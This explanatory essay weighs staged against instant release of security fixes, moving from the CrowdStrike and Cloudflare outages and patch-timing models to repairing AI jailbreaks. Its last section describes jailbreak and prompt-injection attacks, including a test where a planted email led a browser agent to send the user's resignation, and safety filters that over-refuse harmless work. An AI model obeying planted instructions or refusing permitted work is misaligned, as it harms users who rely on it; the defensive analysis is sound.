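A bad release can also delay later releases. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024) notes that CrowdStrike paused this type of content update after the crash and planned to resume on 7 August, nineteen days after the failure. Cloudflare stopped all release work on its firewall after the 2019 outage and froze changes to its whole network after the one in December 2025. A supplier that skips a few hours of staging on each update may lose weeks of updates when one goes wrong. This is a strong argument for staging because the argument for speed also rests on reducing the time that customers go without the newest protection.

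### How an emergency exemption comes to cover routine changes

In each of these cases the company defended its instant channel by pointing to emergencies, then used it for something else. CrowdStrike used it to gather data, and Cloudflare used it to measure a rule that blocked nothing, to send out a file it replaced every five minutes, and to turn off a testing tool.

This happens partly because suppliers attach the exemption to a type of change. Software can tell whether a change is a firewall rule or a configuration file, but someone has to judge whether each change is urgent, ten or more times a day. It is much simpler to let all firewall rules go out at once because some of them must.

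Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, writes that a system for releasing configuration gradually is expensive to build and slows every deployment, while its benefits go unnoticed when it works. He thinks such a system makes little sense for smaller companies. An engineer with a routine change therefore has good reason to skip staging and use the fast path if the rules allow it.

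The channel then builds a good record. CrowdStrike trusted the July rules partly because earlier ones of the same kind had caused no trouble. But none of those had used the 21st field, so their success was not evidence that a rule using it would be safe. Cloudflare's kill switch also had a good record, but on other types of rules. Thousands of safe releases show that the usual kind of change is safe, but they can also make people less careful with an unusual one.

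Symantec's experience could have warned CrowdStrike. Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that a faulty update from Symantec, another security company, also crashed Windows in 2007. He said Symantec then built a way to restore machines automatically, began releasing updates incrementally, and moved code out of the kernel. Seventeen years later, CrowdStrike's content channel still had no stages. Meyers told the committee that he didn't believe treating content as code was an industry standard even then. That makes CrowdStrike's choice easier to understand, but it also suggests that other suppliers were taking the same risk.

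A supplier could prevent most failures of the whole fleet, without delaying any urgent fix, by staging everything except true emergencies. Suppose that 1% of the changes sent through the instant channel are urgent, and that all changes are equally likely to be faulty. Then 99% of the faulty ones will be routine. Even if haste makes an urgent change ten times as likely to be faulty, about 91% of the faulty ones will still be routine.

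But this argument supports only a narrower exemption. To establish that no fix is too urgent to stage, one would have to show either that suppliers can't keep an exemption narrow or that emergency fixes are especially dangerous.

Cloudflare's history gives some support to the first claim. After the 2019 outage, it decided to stage firewall rules and release them globally at once only in response to active attacks. Graham-Cumming wrote that because of the company's changes "such an outage will never recur". Both outages in 2025 involved other kinds of configuration, which Cloudflare had left exempt from staging and still sent everywhere at once. Nothing in its accounts suggests that engineers had misused the emergency route for firewall rules, so that exemption may have stayed limited to active attacks.

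There is little evidence that haste causes mistakes. CrowdStrike's rules and Cloudflare's 2019 rule both went through the normal checks, and an automatic process generated the November file. Of the four outages, only the December one fits that explanation, and even then the engineers followed their procedure. The emergency seems to have contributed by leading them to use a familiar control on something they had never used it on before. Emergencies probably do this often, since they require unusual actions, but we can't tell how often from one case.

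The December incident is also the best evidence that an urgent fix can be released in stages. Cloudflare was willing to release the larger limit gradually while attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable sites. It could take that time because its blocking rules were already protecting customers. A supplier with no other defense would have faced a harder choice, and none of the four failures shows what it should have done.

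### The attacks that no one counts

Defenders of instant release object that this argument is based on the failures and leaves out the attacks that speed stopped. Prevented break-ins leave little trace, so they get less attention than a worldwide crash. Meyers told the committee that "speed does matter in this domain", and that for a decade CrowdStrike had protected organizations against millions of threats without an incident like this one. Cloudflare could also point out that it had gone six years without a global outage before the one in July 2019, and that more than six years passed before the next comparable one.

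Gergely's list of similar failures has the same weakness. It leaves out the instant releases that worked, so it can't show how often such releases fail. It does show that the problem goes well beyond two companies. The list includes a 2023 outage that cost the monitoring company Datadog $5 million after its machines all installed an operating system update in the same period, and a Google policy change that, in Google's words, "was replicated globally within seconds" and crashed its database servers.

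At 10 to 12 content updates a day, CrowdStrike would have released around 40,000 in ten years. If the July 2024 crash was the only one of its kind, the $5.4 billion loss averages about $135,000 per update. By this rough estimate, instant release was worth it if each update prevented, on average, more than $135,000 of damage that a staged release would have allowed. The real threshold is higher, because the $5.4 billion covers only large US companies. It is also uncertain, because nobody can estimate the frequency of a rare event well from a single case.

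We can't tell from "millions of threats" whether CrowdStrike met that threshold, because staged updates stop attacks too, starting a few hours later. The only added benefit of instant release is preventing damage from attacks that, during those hours, would have gotten past every other defense on machines still waiting for the update. That benefit may be close to zero for an update that gathers data on possible techniques, but it could have been large for the SharePoint rule of May 2019.

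The suppliers' own logs could provide a much better estimate. For each past update, CrowdStrike could count the attacks detected in the first four, twelve and twenty-four hours that older content would have missed. Cloudflare could do the same for firewall rules, counting only requests aimed at vulnerable sites, since many of the rest come from harmless scanners. If a few updates account for nearly all the early detections, and engineers could have identified them in advance, the supplier should send those at once and stage the others. If the early detections are spread evenly over thousands of updates that looked routine, the case for a channel without stages is much stronger.

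The pause in updates after the CrowdStrike crash could also help test whether rapid content updates prevent many break-ins. If they do, CrowdStrike's customers should have had more break-ins in the weeks without updates than in the weeks before and after, compared with customers of similar products that kept updating. The comparison would be imperfect because the pause was short, the outage itself attracted criminals, and sensors without the latest content might have missed the attacks researchers wanted to count. Researchers would need to look for break-ins discovered months later.

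CrowdStrike's customers can now choose to receive content early, at general release, later, or not at all. Comparing these groups would be misleading, because Meyers suggested the longer waits for mission-critical systems, which may be better defended and more attractive to attackers. For a fairer test, researchers could randomly assign similar machines, within organizations that agreed to take part, to receive routine updates immediately or twelve hours later, then compare break-ins and crashes in the two groups. Break-ins are rare on any one machine, so the test would need a very large number of machines, which CrowdStrike has.

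## Setting the delay by weighing two risks

A trial of that kind would measure both the break-ins a delay allows and the failures it prevents, which a third group of fleet operators wants to compare. This group thinks the right delay could be anything from zero to several weeks, depending on the fix.

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), Beattie, Arnold and colleagues turned this view into a formula for system administrators, who decide when to install a patch that someone else has released. Two worms, Code Red and Nimda, had recently spread so fast that some analysts doubted anyone could patch in time.

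### The 2002 rule

Whether a patch is bad is settled on the day it comes out, but administrators learn the answer only gradually. Each week that other people run it without trouble makes a hidden fault less likely. Meanwhile attackers hear about the hole and share tools for exploiting it, so an unpatched machine is in growing danger. Beattie and colleagues describe this with five quantities, where t is the time since the patch's release:

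- p_fail(t) is the chance that installing the patch at time t causes a failure.
- p_breach(t) is the chance that leaving the patch off leads to a break-in.
- e_patch is the expense of installing the patch.
- e_recover is the expense of recovering from a bad patch, including lost work.
- e_breach is the expense of recovering from a break-in, including the investigation.

The expected cost of patching at time t is p_fail(t) × e_recover + e_patch. The expected cost of not patching is p_breach(t) × e_breach. The administrator should install the patch as soon as the first cost is no greater than the second.

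Two simplifications make the rule shorter. Automatic updates cost almost nothing to install, so e_patch drops out. Beattie and colleagues then write the cost of a break-in as a multiple of the cost of a bad patch, e_breach = C × e_recover. Dividing both sides by e_recover leaves:

p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t)

If C is 5 and the patch has a 10% chance of being bad, the administrator should install it once the chance of a break-in reaches 2%. C is probably above one in most cases, because cleaning up after an intruder usually means reinstalling the machine, finding out what happened and checking that the recovered data are safe. It could be below one if, for example, a patch corrupts files for a year before anyone notices.

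### What the first data showed

To estimate p_fail, Beattie and colleagues went through 136 entries in the CVE catalog from 1999 to 2001. Of the 112 patches they could judge, suppliers later revised or withdrew 20, or 18%. The median time before an announcement that a patch was bad was 17.5 days. The mean was 64.2 days, because one fault took 500 days to come to light. Three of the replacement patches were faulty too.

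An administrator who waited 17.5 days still had about a 10% chance of installing a bad patch, down from 18% with no wait. Half of the bad patches were known by then, but the other 10 were among the 102 patches that still looked fine.

A revised patch was not always harmful. One Microsoft patch caused no trouble for four months, until it conflicted with a newly released service pack, but Beattie and colleagues counted it as bad for the full six months before its revision. They may also have missed some bad patches, because a catalog entry often pointed only to the supplier's first notice.

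Beattie and colleagues had no comparable data for p_breach, because many victims never reported attacks and nobody knew how many vulnerable machines there were. The Honeynet Project had put deliberately vulnerable computers online and seen attackers take some over within days, but a company's server might be in more or less danger than those. They therefore told administrators to estimate p_breach for themselves. For those who couldn't, Beattie and colleagues suggested patching at either 10 or 30 days, where the curve of resolved problems bends.

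This shortcut leaves out the risk of attack. Both delays come only from the record of bad patches, so an administrator would wait ten days whether or not anyone was attacking the hole. The bends also come from a small sample, and Beattie and colleagues wanted more data to be confident that they were real.

### Why the crossing point is not the best moment

Beattie and colleagues also claim that total risk is lowest where the two risk curves cross. This is wrong in general. Suppose that installing a patch on day t carries an expected loss of 100e^(−t/10) from a bad patch, and that the expected loss from break-ins up to that day is 0.5t. The curves cross near day 22, when each loss is about 11 and the total is about 22. But waiting one more day would cut the first loss by about 1.1 and add only 0.5 to the second. The total keeps falling until about day 30, when it reaches 20.

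The error is small in this example, but it grows and changes direction when attackers are fast. If the loss from break-ins rises by 20 a day, the curves cross after three and a half days, when the total loss is about 141. Installing the patch immediately would keep the total to 100, because the first day of waiting adds 20 to the loss from break-ins and saves less than 10. An administrator who followed the crossing rule would therefore wait too long in an emergency.

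The rule compares the size of the two risks, but deciding whether to wait another day requires knowing how much each will change that day. Waiting makes sense as long as the expected loss from a bad patch is falling faster than the expected loss from break-ins is rising.

### How often fixes are bad

Later measurements suggest that the 18% was not a fluke. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) studied Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parts of a program run, were incorrect most often, at 39%. Developers who had never worked on the files involved wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, which could matter in an emergency if the engineer on duty doesn't know the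 code.

Those figures cover bugs of all kinds. Security fixes tend to be smaller and touch fewer files. In open-source projects, roughly 7% of them only partly fix the vulnerability, and roughly 5% introduce a new error. The true rates are probably higher, because these estimates rely on developers linking a later correction to the original fix.

A supplier deciding how long to wait should care mainly about fixes that introduce a new error. An incomplete fix leaves a machine no worse off, and a canary group running it will look healthy. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) finds that incomplete fixes go unnoticed for two to seven months, far longer than any supplier could hold back an urgent fix. It also finds that they are becoming rarer in Linux.

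Even 5% is too high an estimate of the chance that a fix will crash a fleet, since many new errors affect only a few users or a rarely used feature. CrowdStrike's record suggests a much lower rate for content updates, about one disaster in 40,000 releases. Because the rate depends heavily on the kind of change and how it was tested, a supplier would do better to use its own history than any published average.

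### Why ten days is now too long

When Beattie and colleagues wrote, the best available data showed that exploitation peaked long after a patch came out, so a ten-day wait seemed acceptable for many machines. Attacks can now begin within hours, as they did with React2Shell, and an administrator who waits ten days to patch a flaw like that will do so long after the attacks begin.

Some faults also show up sooner than they did in 2002, when a bad patch usually became public knowledge after customers complained and the supplier revised its notice. A supplier that receives crash reports from its own fleet can now spot a crash within minutes. Because both kinds of news now arrive sooner, it makes more sense to measure the delay for an urgent fix in minutes or hours.

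Who chooses the delay has often changed too. In 2002, administrators could wait and learn from other people's machines, which works only if those people don't also wait. With automatic updates, the supplier chooses the delay and has to learn from the machines it updates.

### The supplier's version of the rule

The following model of the supplier's choice is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. A supplier has a finished fix and can either send it to the whole fleet or try it on a small canary group for T hours first. Four other quantities matter:

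- q is the chance that the fix is bad, meaning here that it crashes every machine that installs it.
- d is the chance that the trial stage reveals a bad fix in time to stop it.
- h is the chance, per hour, that attackers breach a machine that doesn't have the fix.
- C is the cost of a breach divided by the cost of a crash.

For each machine outside the canary group, the trial stage prevents an expected q × d crashes. It also leaves that machine open to attack for T hours, which costs h × T breaches, each as bad as C crashes. The stage is therefore worth having if:

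q × d > h × T × C

The size of the fleet cancels out, because each extra machine adds to both sides equally.

Suppose a fleet has one million machines and a 1% canary, with q = 0.001, d = 1 and C = 5. Sending the fix to everyone at once causes an expected 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 crashes. With a one-hour trial, a bad fix crashes only the 10,000 canary machines, so the expected number of crashes falls to 10. The other 990,000 machines stay exposed for that hour. If h is 0.00001, attackers breach an average of 9.9 of them. Counting each breach as five crashes adds 49.5, for a total of 59.5, which is far below 1,000.

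A faster attack changes the answer. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, counting a breach as five crashes.

| Hourly chance of a breach (h) | Send at once | One-hour stage | Five-minute stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 59.5 | 14.1 |
| 0.0002 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,960 | 422.5 |

At h = 0.0002, when attackers breach about 200 of the waiting machines per hour, the one-hour stage and instant release cause equal harm. At h = 0.001, the one-hour stage causes almost five times as much harm as instant release, but a five-minute stage causes less than either. A supplier facing a fast attack should therefore consider shortening the stage before dropping it.

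The last column is too optimistic because it assumes that five minutes is enough to reveal every bad fix. At h = 0.001, the five-minute stage is worthwhile only if it catches more than about 42% of bad fixes. It would catch most crashes at startup but miss the memory leak that took six hours to appear.

A supplier can use the inequality to check whether a given trial stage is better than none, but not to find the best length. The trial should end when another minute of watching would add as much risk from attackers as it removes from bad fixes. Suppose half of all bad fixes are detected in the first ten minutes, half of the rest in the next ten, and so on. With the same q and C, the best trial lasts about 64 minutes at h = 0.00001 and about 31 minutes at h = 0.0001. At h = 0.001 the supplier should skip the trial, because even in the first minutes the risk from attackers grows faster than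 the risk from a bad fix falls.

### Numbers that nobody has

The main objection to this approach is that suppliers rarely know q or h. The two rates above for bad fixes, 5% and one in 40,000, differ by a factor of 2,000. At the lower rate, a one-hour stage is worthwhile only up to h = 0.000005, while at the higher rate it is worthwhile up to h = 0.01, when attackers are taking over nearly 10,000 waiting machines an hour.

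Published figures on attackers' speed don't supply h either. Those figures mostly record when someone first exploited a flaw somewhere, and a supplier can't work out from that what share of its own fleet attackers will reach in the next hour.

Even rough estimates can be enough to decide many cases. Waiting an hour before releasing CrowdStrike's July 2024 file or switching off Cloudflare's testing tool would have added almost no risk of a breach, so almost any chance of a crash would have justified a trial. In both cases, a supplier could be wrong about h by a factor of a hundred and still make the right decision.

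The delay is hard to set when attackers are active and the fix is risky. These conditions may occur together, since a fast attack leaves less time to test the fix in the laboratory. If haste raises q while the attack raises h, the effects partly cancel, so an emergency is a weaker reason to skip the trial than it would be if only h rose.

### When everything fails together

So far the model treats a million crashes on one day as a million times as bad as one crash. The CrowdStrike outage suggests that the real harm is greater. Suppose each crash does five times as much harm when the whole fleet crashes at once. Instant release then has an expected harm of 5,000 instead of 1,000. Even at h = 0.001, the one-hour stage now has a slightly lower expected harm, 4,960, although about 990 machines would still be breached.

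A supplier might also choose the trial to avoid a rare disaster. Sending the fix at once means a 99.9% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 0.1% chance that a million machines crash. With the trial, the supplier accepts a small but steady number of breaches to avoid that crash. Someone running hospitals or emergency call centers could reasonably prefer this even if the breaches do somewhat more harm on average, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

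But mass breaches can overwhelm people too. If a worm takes over 100,000 machines in an hour while they wait for the fix, there won't be enough investigators to clean them up, and attackers may use the captured machines against others. C then rises along with h. The extra harm from synchronized failure is therefore a clear reason to stage the rollout when attacks are slow or scattered, but a much less clear one during an outbreak.

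### A government rule based on risk

The US agency CISA (2026) has made a version of this reasoning mandatory for federal civilian agencies. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, sets how quickly they must fix each security hole. The directive addresses when customers should install a patch, as Beattie and colleagues did, and doesn't regulate how suppliers release one.

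The directive replaced a flatter rule from 2021. As Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains, agencies previously had 14 days to fix newer flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities and six months for older ones. Tenable sells software for managing such flaws and welcomed the change. Under the new rule, four yes-or-no questions set the deadline:

- Can someone outside the agency's network reach the affected machine?
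- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw, so an agency only has to answer the first. The sixteen possible combinations of answers lead to five outcomes, and Tenable gives these typical cases for them.

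| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for earlier break-ins | In the catalog and gives total control |
| 3 days | Not in the catalog, but reachable from outside, automatable and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalog, and several dangerous ones outside it |
| 60 days | Not reachable from outside, automatable, gives only partial control |
| Next system upgrade | "No" to all four questions |

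According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, an agency can get a longer deadline by taking a system off the internet, and a new entry in the catalog can shorten a deadline immediately.

In terms of the supplier's model, the first three questions are rough measures of h and the fourth is a rough measure of C. None of them measures q, so a patch with a poor record gets the same deadline as a reliable one. The deadline also doesn't depend on how much harm a crash would do on the machine in question. CISA's rule therefore accounts only for the risk of attack.

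That is less of a defect than it seems, because the deadlines are upper limits. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that certifies cloud services, reminds providers of this and urges them to act much faster. An agency with three days can use part of that time for a trial on a few machines, but it shouldn't use all of it. With the example's q of 0.001 and C of 5, a 72-hour trial is worthwhile only if attackers breach fewer than about three waiting machines per million each hour.

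The rule is also selective. CyberScoop reports that when CISA examined one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell in the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. A CISA official told reporters that the deferrals should free up time for the most urgent patches. Agencies could use that time to test those patches, although the directive doesn't guarantee that they will.

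Four yes-or-no answers are easier to check than estimates of h and C, but less precise. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) warns that information on automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify, and that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs asks who will ensure agencies assess their risks properly instead of ticking a box.

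### What the directive offers on testing

CISA's accompanying guidance puts more emphasis on finding intruders than on testing patches. For the most dangerous flaws, Inside Privacy lists a sequence of steps that starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalog and doesn't include testing the patch. Within two hours, an agency should decide whether the flaw calls for the fastest response. Between two and 24 hours, it should save evidence that would be lost if a machine shut down, and then install critical patches. It should analyze the evidence over the next day and report its findings by the end of the third day.

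The guidance comes closest to allowing for bad patches in its answers to common questions. Wiley Rein reads these as making the available patch the default remedy and telling agencies to contact CISA about special cases that might cause "severe difficulty". An agency whose trial machines crashed could presumably contact CISA, but it would have had to run the trial on its own initiative.

FedRAMP more explicitly allows cloud providers to take extra time. Its rules require them to meet CISA's deadlines for known exploited flaws unless there are "valid technical reasons" not to. A provider can also take longer over the full fix if it first reduces the danger in another way, so that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the machine from the internet. In the model, this lowers h, which allows a longer trial.

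Agencies seem unlikely to run trials without being told to. NIST acknowledges in its practice guide on patching that patches can make systems less available and that many organizations struggle to test them before deployment. Wiley Rein calls the new timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The search for intruders will compete for the same staff, and IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) advises organizations to prepare for investigations that go beyond a simple checklist.

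Starting 7 December 2026, agencies must meet the new deadlines. An agency that follows the guidance's 24-hour schedule for the most dangerous flaws will have at most a few hours to watch a patch on trial machines. It will need to choose those machines and practice a rollback before CISA lists the flaw.

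## Fast fixes for jailbreaks and unsafe behaviour in AI models

The developer of a hosted AI model runs every copy itself and can often change them all within hours, so most of the delay comes from preparing and testing the fix. A federal agency with three days to install a patch, by contrast, first has to get it onto its own machines. The flaws also differ from those in conventional software. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse, such as helping to write malware. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so developers expect to keep repairing models after release.

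### Three ways to repair a model

The fastest fix is to add a line to the system prompt, which can reach every user within minutes or hours without changing the model's weights. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, explains that the rules on when the model must ask for the user's approval, such as before a payment, are in the system message. OpenAI put them there partly so that it can change them quickly if a problem turns up.

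However, the new line affects every conversation, including the great majority unrelated to the jailbreak. It can do harm there that tests missed, as the instruction to make Claude Code less wordy did. A prompt edit is also a weak defense against jailbreaks, because many of them work by getting the model to disregard its instructions.

A developer can also retrain the safety classifier on examples of the new attack. This changes what the classifier lets through but not the model itself. Retraining takes days or more, while deployment takes only hours. The usual side effect is *over-refusal*, the rejection of harmless requests, which mostly affects people whose work resembles an attacker's, such as security engineers and biologists.

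Fine-tuning the model means training it further on examples of the attack, paired with the answers it should have given. This changes the weights, so the model can learn to refuse even when no classifier flags the request. It is the slowest of the three repairs and usually takes weeks. Because the same weights produce every answer, any damage from the fine-tuning can appear in conversations on any topic.

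A prompt edit can serve as a stopgap until a slower fix is ready. OpenAI gave some earlier models extra instructions to stop them from overwriting users' files, then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the instructions. In OpenAI's test, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwriting (0.83 against 0.88). Both scored 0.44 on finishing the task correctly without overwriting anything.

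### Why developers hurry

A jailbreak is usually a piece of text, so once someone posts a working one, other people can copy it without understanding it. Anyone with an account can already reach the vulnerable model, so they don't have to search for an unpatched server as attackers did with React2Shell.

Users of a hosted model also have nothing to install, so the only delay is the supplier's, as with automatic content updates. The jailbreak works for everyone until the supplier releases the fix.

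A jailbreak fix released in stages may reduce risk by less than the share of copies fixed. An unpatched server mainly endangers its owner, but an unfixed copy of a model can help anyone who reaches it attack someone else. An attacker needs only one copy on which the jailbreak still works, so fixing 90% of the copies could barely hinder someone determined.

The slowest step may be getting the report of a jailbreak to someone who can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If a report takes two weeks to reach the right engineer, skipping a two-hour trial of the fix saves little time by comparison.

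Anthropic has drafted a scale for judging how urgent a jailbreak is, working with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can get hold of it

A public jailbreak gets the top score on the last measure, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which staff may raise but not lower.

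In the supplier's model, the first two measures are rough guides to C, the cost of a breach, and the last two to h, the hourly chance of one. Like CISA's four questions, the scale doesn't measure q, the chance that the fix is bad. Staff can also raise the level when no fix is likely soon, which will put the most pressure on them to quickly repair some of the jailbreaks that are hardest to repair well.

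### What a filter can learn from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) first set out fast repair as a strategy. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defenses within hours of their release. The paper proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole family after seeing a few examples, instead of relying on a defense that resists everything.

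They tested this with six known families of jailbreak and three models: GPT-4o and two smaller ones with public weights. A filter screened each request before it reached the model. For each family, they gave the defender one or more successful attacks and had another language model write 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They updated the defense using the imitations and harmless requests, then tested it on new attacks from the same families and on altered versions that had not been used in the update.

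Fine-tuning the filter worked best of the five methods. After one example per family, it cut the success rate of new attacks by an average of 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 imitations.

A method based on regular expressions, the kind of pattern behind Cloudflare's 2019 outage, also did well against the same families but much worse against altered versions. The method closest to a prompt edit, of the five, added protective text to each request. It beat the fine-tuned filter when there were no imitations to learn from, but barely improved as more became available. This is consistent with using such text as a stopgap while the developer prepares a better filter.

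All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues considered the increase acceptable. It was smallest for the fine-tuned filter, whose threshold they had set to keep refusals at their original level. They also warned that part of this filter's good result may come from training on the same collection of ChatGPT conversations that they used to measure refusals. That collection had already been screened for inappropriate content, so it probably contained few of the borderline requests that an oversensitive filter would wrongly block.

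The study measured speed by the number of examples, not by the time from report to release. It also assumed that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is easier for some harms than others. The study limited the strategy to cases where each failure does little damage. Repairing the model the same afternoon would be too late if a single answer could help someone cause a catastrophe.

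### Classifiers built for revision

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that makes such updates easier. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed, and uses it to generate large amounts of synthetic data to train two classifiers. One screens requests, and the other screens the model's answer as it is being written. To cover a new threat, the developer can revise the rules, generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

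A classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that is obvious from the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) therefore describes a successor that judges each answer in context. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Together with classifiers that read the model's internal signals, this cut compute to one-fortieth of that used by the baseline, which applied the more compute-intensive method to every exchange.

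Testers spent more than 1,700 hours *red-teaming* the system, or trying to break its safeguards. No attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Even that rate can mean many refusals for each attack stopped. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, and 100 of them use a new jailbreak to ask for something harmful. A classifier that refuses 0.05% of traffic blocks 50,000 requests. If those include all 100 attacks and the rest are harmless, it blocks about 500 harmless requests for each attack. That is justified if one attack could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if the answer is already in a textbook.

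A developer can also look for vulnerabilities before anyone else finds them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is about an agent, a model that clicks and types in a web browser on the user's behalf. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation instead.

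OpenAI trained a second model to generate such attacks. The model tests each attack on a simulated agent and revises it based on the agent's reasoning and actions. When it finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it and looks for ways to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. By December 2025, OpenAI had released one retrained version of the agent to all Atlas users.

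OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop, but it did not publish how long a repair took or any measurement of side effects. When a company finds an attack in its own laboratory, h is close to zero until an outsider finds the same attack, so the repair is a good candidate for a long trial. The loop can also work on attacks already in use, for which h is not close to zero.

### How long repairs took in 2026

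Developers rarely publish how long they take to fix a reported flaw, but published dates sometimes set an upper limit. Four outside organizations began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026. OpenAI states in the system card, dated 9 July, that it dealt with all their findings before launch, so no fix took more than 36 days. Many were probably much faster, since the testers and OpenAI's engineers worked together iteratively throughout.

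The most detailed public case is that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the US government stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The government issued its order on 12 June, three days after the release, and Anthropic withdrew the model.

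On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Officials had wanted a result within about three days. The retraining may have taken less than eighteen days, because that period also included talks with the government and a review of the evidence.

The jailbreak may not have been urgent. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and each day of waiting added little risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity was still in dispute.

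A quick update may also leave outsiders unable to tell whether it worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem in the deployed system kept AISI from confirming how effective the final version was.

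### Harmless requests that the fix blocks

Anthropic says the new classifier for Fable 5 also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it gave no figure. The increase was partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. CNAS argues that defenders often have to overcorrect in this way to counter the newest attacks.

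Loosening a filter can take much longer than tightening it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining, and checking that the classifier still caught dangerous requests. The update came out on 7 August, two months after launch. In tests, it cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

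Anthropic was therefore willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the diverted requests, such as questions about symptoms or lab results. The company defends the broad block by saying that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. That is a reasonable defense for a dangerous subject, particularly as people still got an answer from another model. But an overbroad emergency filter can stay in place for weeks after the emergency, because narrowing it safely takes careful work.

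OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It conceded that this would inconvenience innocent users, and it let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards on its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, might pause or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity.

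Better training can reduce this cost. The GPT-5.6 system card gives scores on biology questions for four generations of models, measured without the separate classifiers:

| Model | Safe responses to severe-risk requests | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe responses to the most dangerous requests fell by more than half, but wrongful refusals doubled, from about 15% to 30%. GPT-5.5 then cut wrongful refusals to about 8% with almost no loss of safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But these are whole new models, which developers had months to train and test. An engineer who has to stop a jailbreak within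 hours will more often reduce unsafe responses but increase wrongful refusals, as happened with GPT-5.4.

### Repairs that stop only the known attack

A narrow fix can fully block one attack and still leave the model open to others. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards running. After further fixes, that jailbreak succeeded on none of them.

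AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one they reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including the safeguards' exact policy wording and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged, so an outsider would probably need longer.

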